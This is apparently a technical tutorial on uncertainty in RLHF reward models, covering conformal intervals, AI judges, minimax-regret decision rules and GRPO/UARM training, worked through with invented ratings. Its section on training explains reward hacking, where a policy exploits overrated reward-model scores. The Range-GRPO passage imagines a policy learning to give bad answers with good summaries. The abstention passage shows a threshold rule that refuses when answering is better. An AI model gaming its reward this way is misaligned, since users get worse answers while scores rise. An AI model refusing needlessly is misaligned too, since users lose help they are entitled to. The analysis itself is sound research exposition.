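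To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, they calculated the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means. The mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixed data had the lowest share under both models, but the two models' values differ so much that a developer should compare datasets only with the same model.

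### What comparisons cannot reveal

The 18 comparisons in the invented table don't determine whether A or B has the higher average utility. Labeller 3 rated B 40 and 44. If these ratings had been 53 and 55, B would still have come last in both sessions, and its average would be 78, above A's average of 70. If both had been 0, the comparisons would also be the same, but B's average would be 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

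Comparisons also leave the unit of width undetermined. In the mean-and-variance model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of the formula's fraction by 10, so every choice probability stays the same. An interval of [1, 3] and one of [10, 30] can therefore come from equally good fits. The categorical model leaves even more undetermined, because its loss depends only on the order of the utility values. We could move them closer together in one part of the scale and further apart in another without changing the loss.

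Multiplying all interval endpoints by the same positive number does not change which intervals overlap, so it does not affect comparisons between responses to one prompt. But labellers usually compare responses only within a prompt, so the comparisons allow a different multiplier for every prompt, in addition to the free constant that Bradley–Terry models already have. A width of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that people disagree more about the first. The relative widths that the network learns depend on its design and initial weights as well as the labels.

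Fixing the scale requires extra information or an assumption. The simplest source of information is a set of ratings in which a point means the same thing across prompts. Graded comparisons also help, because the expected share of ties depends on the scale. For two responses with equal means, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts 76% ties if both standard deviations are 0.3 but only 44% if both are 0.6, and these predictions can be checked against the labels. The unit of the scale is then set by the smallest difference that labellers report, which the model assumes is the same for everyone.

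Even with a fixed unit, the data may be too sparse to separate the means from the spreads. For $n$ responses to one prompt, there are $n$ means and $n$ standard deviations. Two of these can be set arbitrarily to fix the zero and the unit, which leaves $2n-2$ quantities to estimate from $n(n-1)/2$ choice probabilities. Two responses give one probability for two unknowns, and three responses give three probabilities for four unknowns. There are enough probabilities only with four or more responses. The Anthropic data has two responses per conversation, so any spread that a model learns from it must come from patterns across prompts.

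Assuming that utilities are independent causes a further error, because a labeller's tastes affect the utilities of both responses they compare. All three labellers prefer A to E in both sessions, but the model, given the correct means and standard deviations, predicts that only 71% of choices will favour A. It predicts that 82% will favour B over a version of B with every rating lowered by 30 points, although every labeller prefers the original.

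To fit such unanimous choices, the model has to shrink the standard deviations relative to the gap between the means. Developers who mostly compare similar responses therefore tend to get intervals that are too narrow relative to differences in quality, and the error is largest for the most controversial responses.

### Calibrating the intervals

A model can satisfy any of these losses on its training data and still produce intervals that are too narrow for new responses. *Split conformal calibration* corrects the widths using labels that the model has not seen. With 99 such labels and a target coverage of 90%, it works as follows:

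1. The developer trains the reward model and then stops changing it.
2. For each of the 99 held-out cases, the developer calculates the distance between the model's prediction and the observed rating.
3. The developer sorts the 99 distances and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 14 points.
4. For a new response with a predicted rating of 70, the interval is [56, 84].

If a new case is like the 99 others, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, whatever the distribution of ratings and however poor the model, though a poor model gets wider intervals. With $n$ cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, the developer takes the distance in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

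The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage varies between sets of 99 cases with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% for a particular set would not be surprising.

The basic version gives every response an interval of the same width, which makes it useless for telling B from A. *Conformalised quantile regression* starts from predicted bounds instead. For each held-out case it calculates how far the rating $v$ lies outside the interval,

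$$s = \max(l - v,\; v - u),$$

which is negative if the rating lies inside. It then moves both bounds outwards by the 90th smallest $s$. If that is 5, the interval [40, 95] becomes [35, 100]. If it is −3, the intervals were wider than necessary, and this one shrinks to [43, 92].

The guarantee applies only to labels like the ones collected. If the held-out labels are averages over three people, the intervals will cover averages, and many individual ratings may fall outside them. If 99 ratings come from three people, the next rating by one of them is probably similar to the others, but a new labeller's rating may not be. To cover new labellers, a developer would have to hold out people instead of individual ratings.

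Coverage can also be uneven. If a fifth of responses are controversial, and the intervals contain 96% of ratings for the ordinary responses but only 66% for the controversial ones, overall coverage is still 90%. A developer can detect this unevenness by measuring coverage separately for different types of prompt and for responses with wide and narrow predicted intervals.

### When the policy changes

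Calibration can fail when a policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a related failure in conformal calibration used to decide which of a language model's claims are reliable enough to keep. When the calibration claims came from a different source than the test claims, the share of correct claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

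In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) try to correct for changes in a policy's responses while it is training. They use a language model to summarise each response with a few judgements, and train a classifier to tell whether a summary describes a response from the original policy or the current one. They use the classifier's output to estimate how much more common each kind of response has become. If a kind grows from 10% of responses to 50%, its calibration errors count five times as much when the developer looks for the cut-off.

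The new response also has a weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error as a precaution. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1, a response whose weight exceeds 11 accounts for more than a tenth of the total weight, so the 90% cut-off is infinite and the interval covers the whole scale. This is sensible when the calibration set contains little information about the response, but it depends on the classifier detecting that the response is unusual. The method also assumes that responses with the same summary have the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. This assumption would fail if the policy learned to produce bad answers with good summaries.

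In a small synthetic task with a target coverage of 90%, these intervals averaged 93% to 94% coverage during training and were 0.36 to 0.43 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. All the methods compared used the same reweighted intervals, so the comparison does not show how much the reweighting helped. Lee and colleagues note that an earlier method, UARM, does not explicitly correct for such shifts. The intervals cover a reference reward, which is a known rank in this task and the correctness of an answer in their larger experiments. Neither depends on people's disagreement about a response.

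### Intervals for AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge responses. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods on such ratings. Each method used the probabilities that a judge model assigned to the ratings 1 to 5 to predict an interval intended to contain the human score 90% of the time. The human score was the average of three people's ratings for two sets of summaries, and a rating of overall quality for four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 examples each. The researchers used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, over 30 random splits.

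The following table gives the average width and coverage for some of their results with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the judge. R2CCP is a conformal method that treats predicting a number as a classification problem. The last column comes from *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026), which combined the intervals from three judges.

| What people rated | Conformalised quantile regression | R2CCP | R2CCP, three judges |
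|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | 1.16, 93.9% | 0.69, 90.4% | 0.66, 90.7% |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.67, 92.5% | 2.30, 90.1% | 2.44, 89.8% |
| Maths reasoning (GSM8K) | 3.46, 95.6% | 1.88, 85.3% | 1.97, 85.9% |
| Reading and reasoning (DROP) | 3.83, 96.4% | 2.29, 86.4% | 2.36, 86.0% |

The intervals are wide for most practical purposes, since the whole scale is only 4 points long. On the reasoning problems, quantile regression reached the target coverage with intervals that covered nearly everything, and the narrower intervals fell short of it. Among the seven methods that predict continuous bounds, the lowest coverage was 68.9%, on DROP with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets were too small for good calibration. But exact split conformal calibration reaches its target on average with any number of cases above a small minimum,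 so some of these methods probably depart from the exact procedure.

Part of the shortfall was easy to repair. People can only give certain scores, and many of the missed scores were just outside an interval. Moving the bounds to permitted scores raised coverage in nearly every setting, in one case from 86.0% to 95.5% with no change in the average width. The researchers tested the other two methods, which treat the ratings as ordered categories, only with permitted scores as bounds. These methods often did much worse. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one covered only about 14% of the fluency scores.

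A poor judge can still have narrow intervals. For the fluency of summaries, R2CCP with GPT-4o mini had a width of 0.92 and a coverage of 89.4%, but the midpoints had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the human scores. If nearly all summaries receive similar human scores, a judge that ignores the text could also have narrow intervals with good coverage. Using the midpoints reduced the judge's average squared error from 3.91 to 0.44, apparently mostly by correcting a general tendency to score too low or too high. *CS-WCP* (2026), another paper on conformal methods for AI judges, cautions that coverage does not establish that a judge is accurate or unbiased, and recommends treating a very large set of possible verdicts as an abstention.

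The summary experiments also provide little evidence about disagreement between people, because the target is an average rating. If three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5, a narrow interval around 3 is correct.

Liu's method takes a weighted average of the three judges' bounds and then recalibrates the result on another 10% of the data. The reported results do not show that several judges produce better intervals than one. For conformalised quantile regression, the combined widths and coverages are almost exactly the averages of the three single-judge results on all eight tasks. Because the data splits are random, the final recalibration should also bring coverage close to 90% whichever method produced the original intervals, yet one method has a combined coverage of 74.0% on a reasoning task.

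### Disagreement among people and among models

Developers sometimes train several reward models on one dataset, varying the random starting point or the subset of labels, and use the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. This spread shows how much the scores depend on these choices. It can be small even when people disagree about a response, because the models may all have learned the same average.

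Suppose five models each predict a mean rating and a standard deviation across people. The numbers are again invented:

| Response | Five predicted means | Predicted standard deviation across people | Variance across people | Variance among the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 73, 74, 74, 74, 75 | 23 | 529 | 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar response | 40, 55, 70, 80, 90 | 5 | 25 | 316 |

The total variance is the sum of the last two columns, 529 for B and 341 for the unfamiliar response. If a developer used only this total to set the intervals, both responses would get wide intervals of similar size. But more labels would narrow the interval for the unfamiliar response and not the one for B. The predicted standard deviation of 5 is also hard to trust, because the models that produced it predict very different means.

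Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because models that share a pretrained language model and a dataset are likely to share mistakes. For example, all five could give a high score to a confident false answer that the labellers never checked.

The predicted spread across people can also come from features that the model cannot detect, rather than from disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues distinguish hidden context from uncertainty due to limited data, because the effects of hidden context remain however many labels the developer collects. The effects of undetected features remain too. Suppose half of a set of computer programs contain a bug, everyone rates the working programs 90 and the faulty ones 40, and the model cannot tell them apart. With one rating per program, quantile regression will output [40, 90] for all of them, although people agree completely.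 Several ratings of the same program would expose the problem, because they would all be close together.

### A model with separate components

The construction proposed below is meant to keep the differences between labellers, sessions and wordings separate. It combines ideas from the published methods above, but nobody seems to have built or tested it. It needs ratings from labellers who return for a second session and see a reworded prompt in some of the repeats.

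The model outputs a mean $m(x,y)$ and three variances, $\sigma_L^2$ for labellers, $\sigma_S^2$ for sessions and $\sigma_W^2$ for wordings, each passed through the function that keeps widths positive. Because the model takes the prompt as input, the mean can account for any predictable effect of the wording, and $\sigma_W^2$ describes only the remaining variation.

To train the variances, the developer takes two ratings of the same response, subtracts the predicted mean from each, and calculates half the squared gap between the results. If the sources of variation are independent, the expected value depends on what changed between the two ratings:

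| Two ratings of one response | Expected half squared gap |
|---|---|
| Same labeller, new session, same wording | $\sigma_S^2$ |
| Same labeller, new session, new wording | $\sigma_S^2+\sigma_W^2$ |
| Different labellers and sessions, same wording | $\sigma_L^2+\sigma_S^2$ |

The model learns to predict these values by minimising squared error. For B, the half squared gaps average 19 within labellers and 778 between them. The difference gives a labeller variance of about 758, the same as the earlier correction for session noise. This variance is in rating-scale units, which comparisons alone could not supply.

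The developer can then choose which components to combine for a given prediction. All three are relevant to predicting how a new user would rate a response on a given day, but $\sigma_S^2$ should be left out when predicting that user's long-run opinion. For B, though, an interval of 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean would run from 39 to 109, past the end of the scale, because B's ratings form two clusters. Quantile outputs trained on each labeller's average would give better bounds, and the developer could use the variances to explain the interval's width.

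The model could output a short list of numbers $c(x,y)$ for each response, because a single labeller variance would repeat the mistake of treating A and E as independent. It would also learn a list $z_i$ of the same length for each labeller, whose long-run opinion of the response is then $m + c \cdot z_i$. If the entries of $z_i$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the labeller variance of a response is the sum of the squared entries of $c$. For the difference between two responses, it is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. A response and a slightly worse version of it would have nearly identical lists, so the model could predict that everyone prefers the original, however controversial both are.

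The main practical difficulty is that the variance estimates are noisy. If ratings are normally distributed, half the squared gap between two ratings has a standard deviation 1.4 times the variance it estimates, so reducing the standard error to 5% of the variance takes about 800 independent pairs from similar responses. The design with 800 responses and ten returning labellers contains 8,000 repeats, half of them with unchanged wording. That is enough to learn how session noise differs between a few broad types of response, but not between individual responses.

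A developer could test the construction on labellers whose ratings were not used in training. The model should predict which responses those labellers change their minds about and which ones they disagree about with each other. If a model with one width predicts both just as well, the extra outputs are not worth the cost of the second session.

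## Choosing a response when rewards are intervals

A chatbot has to reply even when the intervals don't rank its candidate responses. Suppose a new user sends the prompt from the invented example, and the chatbot can reply with A, B or C. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, which give different results for A and B.

### Rules that use only the bounds

The least controversial step is to discard any response whose whole interval lies below another's. This removes C, because its upper bound of 60 is below A's lower bound of 66. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proves that this step never removes an option that a comparison of differences would keep, so it is safe to apply first. It also needs only 32 bounds for 16 responses, whereas comparing the differences between all pairs takes 240 calculations.

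A cautious developer could then choose the response with the highest lower bound, a rule known as *maximin*. A wins by 66 to 40. An optimist could choose the highest upper bound, and B would win by 95 to 74. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives the upper bound a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the lower bound the rest:

$$(1-w)\,l + w\,u.$$

A then scores $66+8w$ and B scores $40+55w$, so B scores higher than A only when $w$ exceeds 26/47, or about 0.55. At $w = 0.5$ the score is the midpoint of the interval, and A scores higher, at 70 to B's 67.5.

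B has a higher mean rating than A, 74 to 70. The midpoint does not reflect this because it does not depend on where the ratings lie within the range. No single $w$ reproduces both means, since A would need 0.5 and B would need 0.62.

### Regret

A developer may worry less about a low rating than about passing over something much better. *Regret* measures this loss. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision $d$ under a utility function $u$ as

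$$R(d,u) = \max_{d'} u(d') - u(d).$$

The *minimax regret* rule finds each decision's largest regret across all utility functions that might be correct, then chooses the decision with the smallest one.

Suppose first that each response's utility can lie anywhere in its interval, regardless of the other responses' utilities. If we choose A, the worst case is that A is worth 66 and B is worth 95, a regret of 29. If we choose B, A might be worth 74 and B only 40, a regret of 34. For C, the largest regret is 45.

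The regret of 29 combines labeller 1's rating of B with labeller 3's rating of A, but no labeller gave both. If we compare responses only within the same labeller and session, A's largest regret is 25, from labeller 1's first session. B's is 26, from labeller 3, and C's is still 45, because labeller 1 gave both extreme ratings in one session. Treating intervals as independent never lowers the largest regret, because the bounds include every combination of ratings that the labellers gave and many that they didn't.

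| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | 66 | 40 | 50 | A |
| Highest midpoint | 70 | 67.5 | 55 | A |
| Highest upper bound | 74 | 95 | 60 | B |
| Highest mean | 70 | 74 | 55 | B |
| Smallest largest regret, independent intervals | 29 | 34 | 45 | A |
| Smallest largest regret, same labeller and session | 25 | 26 | 45 | A |

Session noise is part of the reason the last row looks like a near tie. If we average each labeller's two sessions first, the largest regrets are 20 for A, 26 for B and 35 for C.

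A developer can use this rule without keeping every rating. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes how to calculate minimax regret from the largest regret for each pair of options, so the developer only needs to store the largest lead that any labeller gave each response over each other response. For A, B and C, that takes six numbers.

Under minimax regret, adding a response nobody would choose can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose a new candidate gets 100 from labeller 1 and 10 from each of the other two, in both sessions. Its largest regret is 80, so it isn't chosen. But it raises A's largest regret to 30, because labeller 1 gave A only 70 in the first session, while B's stays at 26. The rule now selects B. A system that samples its candidates at random could therefore switch between A and B depending on which others it sampled.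 The lower-bound and mean rules don't have this problem.

### Choosing at random

A policy can also randomise. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with uncertain rewards in which picking each of two options half the time gives the best worst case. On the invented ratings, sending A 51% of the time and B 49% cuts the largest expected regret from 25 to 12.7. This is close to the even split that the equal Bradley–Terry rewards produced, and it has the same drawback for users who share labeller 3's taste.

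Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the best probabilities for choosing among responses to a single prompt. Suppose a reward model scores B at 74, A at 70 and C at 55, and each score could be wrong by up to 5 points either way. Their formula gives B a probability of 70% and A 30%. If the possible error is below 2 points, the intervals for A and B no longer overlap and B's probability is 100%. If it is very large, the three probabilities are nearly equal.

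They argue that developers should minimise regret because maximising the worst-case value is too pessimistic. In their main setting, the errors for all responses to a prompt add up to at most a fixed total. If that total is 10 points, a developer who maximises the worst case sends responses A and B equally often, even though the reward model scores B higher. This argument doesn't apply to intervals of equal width, because the response with the highest score also has the highest lower bound.

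They also trained a small language model with each objective and measured its improvement with a separate reward model rather than human judges. The best version of the regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and 0.79 for worst-case value. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17, so the method's advantage over GRPO depends on refinements.

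### Decision processes with imprecise rewards

Minimax regret becomes harder to apply when choices come in sequence. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the current state and the action it takes. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a person who cannot state these rewards exactly but can give an interval for each one.

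They describe a policy by a list $f$ of how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. If $r$ lists the rewards in the same order, the policy's expected value is $r \cdot f$. With $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of rewards that the person's statements allow, they look for the policy that achieves

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\max_{g}\;\big(r \cdot g - r \cdot f\big),$$

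where $g$ is the best policy for the rewards $r$. The resulting number is a guarantee. Whichever rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ are correct, no other policy has an expected value that exceeds the chosen policy's by more than this. Regan and Boutilier credit the criterion to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

Maximin is easier to compute here because a program can solve it one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier explain that solving for regret this way would let the worst case use different rewards at each step, giving an imagined adversary "too much power". They therefore require one consistent set of rewards throughout. Comparing A and B within one labeller's session makes the same correction. In their experiments, the reward for each state and action still varied independently of the others, but their formulation would also allow constraints that link rewards, such as a limit on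 how far B can be ahead of A.

### Which question to ask next

Regan and Boutilier reduce the remaining regret by asking the person "is this reward at least $b$?", with $b$ at the midpoint of the current interval. Either answer halves the interval. They compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest interval. The other multiplies each interval's width by how often the reward matters, either to the current policy or to the rival policy that causes the largest regret, and picks the reward with the highest product.

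We can try one such question on A, B and C, with independent intervals for a single user's utilities. If we choose A without asking, the largest regret is 29. Suppose we ask whether B is worth at least 67.5 to this user. If it is, we choose B, and the largest regret is 6.5, because A might be worth 74. If it isn't, we choose A, and the largest regret is 1.5. Asking whether A is worth at least 70 would help much less. A "yes" would reduce the largest regret to 25, and a "no" would leave it at 29.

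In 20 randomly generated decision processes with 50 rewards each, the second method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50, although proving this took further questions. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. A developer can therefore choose well while knowing very little about most of the rewards, provided the questions concern the rewards that affect the choice.

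Regan and Boutilier found a similar pattern in a simulation of two servers that share computing resources. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. The same way of choosing questions, combined with maximin policies, covered 68% of the combinations and gave worse results. Because its questions were more useful, minimax regret even produced better worst-case values than maximin after the first few rounds.

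In all these tests, a computer answered without error from a known reward function. Real users contradict themselves, and a wrong answer would permanently exclude the correct reward from the interval. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

The method also assumes that each interval contains one correct value. This makes sense for an individual user, but B's interval of [40, 95] mostly reflects differences between people. Asking new labellers about B would not halve the interval, and if its bounds are the lowest and highest ratings, new answers could widen it but not narrow it.

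### What minimax regret costs to compute

Choosing a single reply takes little computation. With 16 responses and 100 labellers, a program finds each labeller's highest rating and subtracts all 16 of that labeller's ratings from it, which takes 1,600 subtractions in total.

Finding the policy that minimises maximum regret in a decision process is NP-hard, and Regan and Boutilier could solve only small problems exactly. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10% and took less than three seconds per calculation in the server example.

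Later work uses *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier report that a small subset of these policies is enough for a close approximation. The full set can be very large, with a theoretical limit of $5^{64}$ policies (a 45-digit number) for 64 states and five actions. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they therefore add and remove policies as the answers come in.

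Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, divide the possible reward functions into regions, each with its own optimal policy, and search by moving between neighbouring regions. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. In processes with 64 states and about 10,700 such policies, an approximate version came within 1% of the smallest possible regret in 32.5 seconds, which the earlier algorithm had not done after 20 minutes. But the rewards in this test depended on only four unknown numbers, and a reward model for language has far more. Applying minimax regret to whole conversations, in which each reply affects what the user says next, would probably require limiting the calculation to a few sampled continuations.

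### Asking the user or abstaining

The system can often avoid the choice between A and B by asking the user what they want. If the three labellers are typical of users, sending B to everyone gives an average rating of 74. A system that knew who shared labeller 3's taste would send A to those users and B to the rest, for an average of 82.7. A clarifying question can raise the average by up to 8.7 points, and the developer should leave it out if the annoyance of being asked would lower ratings by more than that. If the answer identifies the right group only 80% of the time, the gain falls to 4.4 points. These gains depend on how many users share each taste, so a developer can't calculate them from the intervals alone.

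Collecting another label is slower but may help future users. The developer can use the intervals to see which labels could matter. More ratings of C are unlikely to change the choice, but if a new labeller rates both A and B, the developer learns which one that labeller prefers and by how much. If the labeller rates only B, the developer still has to guess the difference.

If the system can neither ask nor wait, it can abstain, for example by declining to answer or passing the conversation to a person. It is better to treat abstention as another response with its own ratings, so that the system abstains only if a refusal does better under the rule the developer uses for the other responses. A system that instead abstains whenever the intervals overlap or the largest regret exceeds some limit may refuse when answering would be better. With a limit of 20 points, it would abstain here because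 even A has a largest regret of 25. But if users rate a refusal at 30, all three labellers would be worse off than with A, which none of them rated below 66.

### Whether one objection should decide

On average, A scores 18 points lower than B for labeller 1 and 20 points lower for labeller 2, but 26 points higher for labeller 3. B is the better choice if the goal is the highest average across labellers, but A is better if the goal is to avoid serving anyone badly, because labellers 1 and 2 would still find A decent, while labeller 3 would find B poor.

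The case against averaging is stronger when the objection is serious. Suppose A averages 70, most users rate B 90, and the rest rate B 0 because its advice is dangerous for people with their medical condition. If fewer than 22% of users object, B still has the higher mean, however great the harm, because they cannot rate it below 0.

Choosing by the lower bound protects this minority, but it also lets one mistaken rating change the choice. If labeller 2 accidentally clicks 0 for A in one session, A's interval becomes [0, 74]. C then has the highest lower bound, at 50, even though every labeller would have rated A above C in both sessions without the mistake. The more labellers rate a response, the more likely it is to have such a mistake. If 1% of ratings are accidental zeros, 63% of responses with 100 ratings will have at least one.

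The lower bound also gives too much influence to people who rate everything harshly. Suppose a fourth labeller gives A 22, B 23 and C 20. B now has the highest lower bound, so this labeller's one-point preference for B overrides labeller 3's 26-point preference for A. Minimax regret is unaffected because it compares the responses within each person's ratings. The fourth labeller would lose only one point with A.

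Caution can also favour bland answers. Suppose half of users rate one response 90 and another 40, the other half do the reverse, and everyone rates a vague third response 41. The third has the highest lower bound, although it is nobody's favourite and the other two average 65. Minimax regret also selects the vague response, because its largest regret is 49 and the others' is 50. Troffaes gives a similar example with six options for betting on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. A guaranteed payment of 2.35 has the best worst case, but at every probability in that range some other bet has a higher expected payoff.

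Developers could compromise by ignoring the 10% of labellers who give the lowest ratings, which would remove most accidents but also any minority smaller than 10%. They could also subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, a method that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists for combining several reward models. With the invented ratings, A wins if that multiple is above about 0.008, so the outcome depends on a number that few people would have an opinion about.

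Xu and Mannor warn that worst-case analysis can be overly conservative, and they compute all the efficient compromises between performance under the best-guess rewards and in the worst case. For mixtures of A and B, each extra point of average rating reduces the lowest expected rating by 6.5 points. The developer still has to decide whether to accept a lower average in return for a higher minimum.

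More detailed labels could settle part of the dispute. If labellers marked whether each low rating concerned danger or taste, a developer could check the danger ratings, reject any response confirmed to be dangerous, and average the remaining ratings. This seems better than applying either rule to every rating, but someone has to decide which objections deserve a veto.

The ratings don't determine which decision rule to use. A developer who maximises the mean accepts that a large enough gain for some users justifies a loss for others. Maximin gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off, even if that person gains one point and everyone else loses fifty. Minimax regret gives priority to the person whose outcome falls furthest short of the best they could have had. All three rules assume that a point means the same for each labeller.

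The ethical question changes if the interval reflects something other than differences between people. If B's ratings had all come from one person on different days, choosing A would not protect a minority. The choice would depend on how that person feels about risk, and the system could ask them. If the ratings came from many people, a developer could ask them all which rule they prefer, but would then need a rule for combining their answers.

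## Training a policy on uncertain rewards

During training, a policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that the model overrates. Scores can then keep rising while the responses get worse in people's judgement, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The policy is most likely to find overrated responses where the scores are least certain. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1 for eight responses and 3 for the other eight. One of the noisier eight will have the highest score about 94% of the time.

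### Group-relative policy optimisation

The InstructGPT generation of models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. *Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does without that network by comparing responses to the same prompt. The policy produces a group of $N$ responses, the reward model gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$, and each response gets an *advantage*

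$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (r_j-m)^2.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO keeps each step small. Once a response's probability has moved in the right direction by a set fraction, such as 20%, moving it further does not improve the objective. GRPO also penalises movement away from a reference model, as in the policy objective from the first section.

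Using the invented mean ratings as scores (70 for A, 74 for B and 55 for C) gives advantages of 0.45, 0.94 and −1.39. GRPO therefore reinforces B about twice as strongly as A.

Adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. This is convenient because comparisons within prompts don't determine the level or unit of the rewards. But it also means scores of 70.0, 70.1 and 70.2 produce the same advantages as scores of 50, 60 and 70. If the reward model is only accurate to within a few points, the differences in the first group are mostly noise, yet they affect the policy update as much as the differences in the second.

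### Four uses of width

Developers can filter out responses with wide intervals, subtract a penalty from their rewards, reduce their weight, or train on the worst case. The table shows each method applied to A, B and C, whose ranges are [66, 74], [40, 95] and [50, 60]. The cut-off, penalty and weight are arbitrary.

| Use of width | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
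| None | 0.45 | 0.94 | −1.39 |
| Filter out responses wider than 30 points | 1.00 | – | −1.00 |
| Subtract 0.2 times the width from each score | 1.09 | 0.24 | −1.33 |
| Multiply B's advantage by 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.19 | −1.39 |
| Replace each score with the lower bound | 1.31 | −1.12 | −0.19 |

Filtering and weighting limit how much the policy learns from B, but they don't teach it to avoid B. Penalising wide intervals or assuming the worst case changes the reward itself, so the policy learns to prefer responses with narrow intervals. Using the lower bounds as rewards discourages B even more than C.

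The choice between a low weight and a penalty depends on why the interval is wide. If the reward model's training data contained nothing like the response, its score is a weak reason to move the policy in either direction, and a low weight makes sense. A penalty is safer if the developer suspects that the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses. If the interval is wide because people disagree, the developer may still know the average rating precisely, and a low weight would waste that information. A penalty in this case favours responses that few people dislike.

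### How UARM weights responses

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method called UARM that reduces the weight of responses with wide intervals. They train a reward model with the pinball loss to predict evenly spaced quantiles of a response's score. Eleven quantiles, for example, divide the predicted scores into ten slices of equal probability. They use the median as the reward.

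The developer then uses a conformal step to set the number of slices in each interval. For each held-out response, the developer finds the shortest block of one slice, then of two adjacent slices, and so on until a block contains the observed score, and records how many slices that block has. If nine slices are enough for 90% of the held-out responses, each new response gets its own shortest block of nine, which is wider when the predicted scores are more spread out.

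Pan and colleagues' proof that the intervals have the right coverage requires each longer block to contain the shorter ones. They justify this by assuming that scores have a single peak, but B's ratings have two, one near 42 and one near 90. The shortest block could start in one cluster and move elsewhere as it lengthens, so the proof doesn't apply to the responses that divide people most clearly.

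In training, UARM treats the width $\varphi_i$ of the interval as a sign of measurement error. It converts the width into a noise variance $v_i$, and subtracts the group's average noise $\bar v$ from the variance of its scores to estimate how much the true rewards vary:

$$v_i = \left(\frac{\varphi_i}{z}\right)^2, \qquad g^2 = \max(0,\; s^2-\bar v) + \zeta.$$

Here $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% interval, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The new advantage is

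$$\tilde A_i = \frac{g^2}{g^2+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-m}{g}.$$

The first fraction is the *reliability weight*. It is close to 1 for a response with little noise and close to 0 for one with a lot.

### A worked example with an outlier

Pan and colleagues motivate the method with an example of four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. One is short and useful and scores 8. Another is long and full of buzzwords but scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66, so it discourages the better response.

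No response in a group of four can get an advantage above $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so a larger outlier mainly harms the other responses. If the reward model had scored the bad response 40, that response's advantage would have risen only to about 1.72, but the useful response's would have fallen to about −0.40.

UARM's effect here depends on the other two scores and the interval widths. Scores of 2.5 and 5.5 fit the stated mean and advantages. For the widths, we assume 20 points for the bad response and 2 points for each of the others.

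| Response | Score | GRPO | UARM as published | UARM with half the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 8 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Ordinary | 5.5 | −0.53 | −1.14 | −0.59 |
| Weak | 2.5 | −0.98 | −2.12 | −1.09 |
| Long, with buzzwords | 20 | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

UARM nearly removes the bad response's advantage, as Pan and colleagues intend, but it discourages the useful response twice as strongly as GRPO did. The formula still subtracts the unweighted mean, which is 9. A positive weight cannot change the sign of an advantage, so the useful response's advantage stays negative and the bad response is still the only one that training encourages. If the mean used the same weights as the advantages, it would fall to 5.6, or to 7.4 with half-widths, and the useful response would be above it in both cases.

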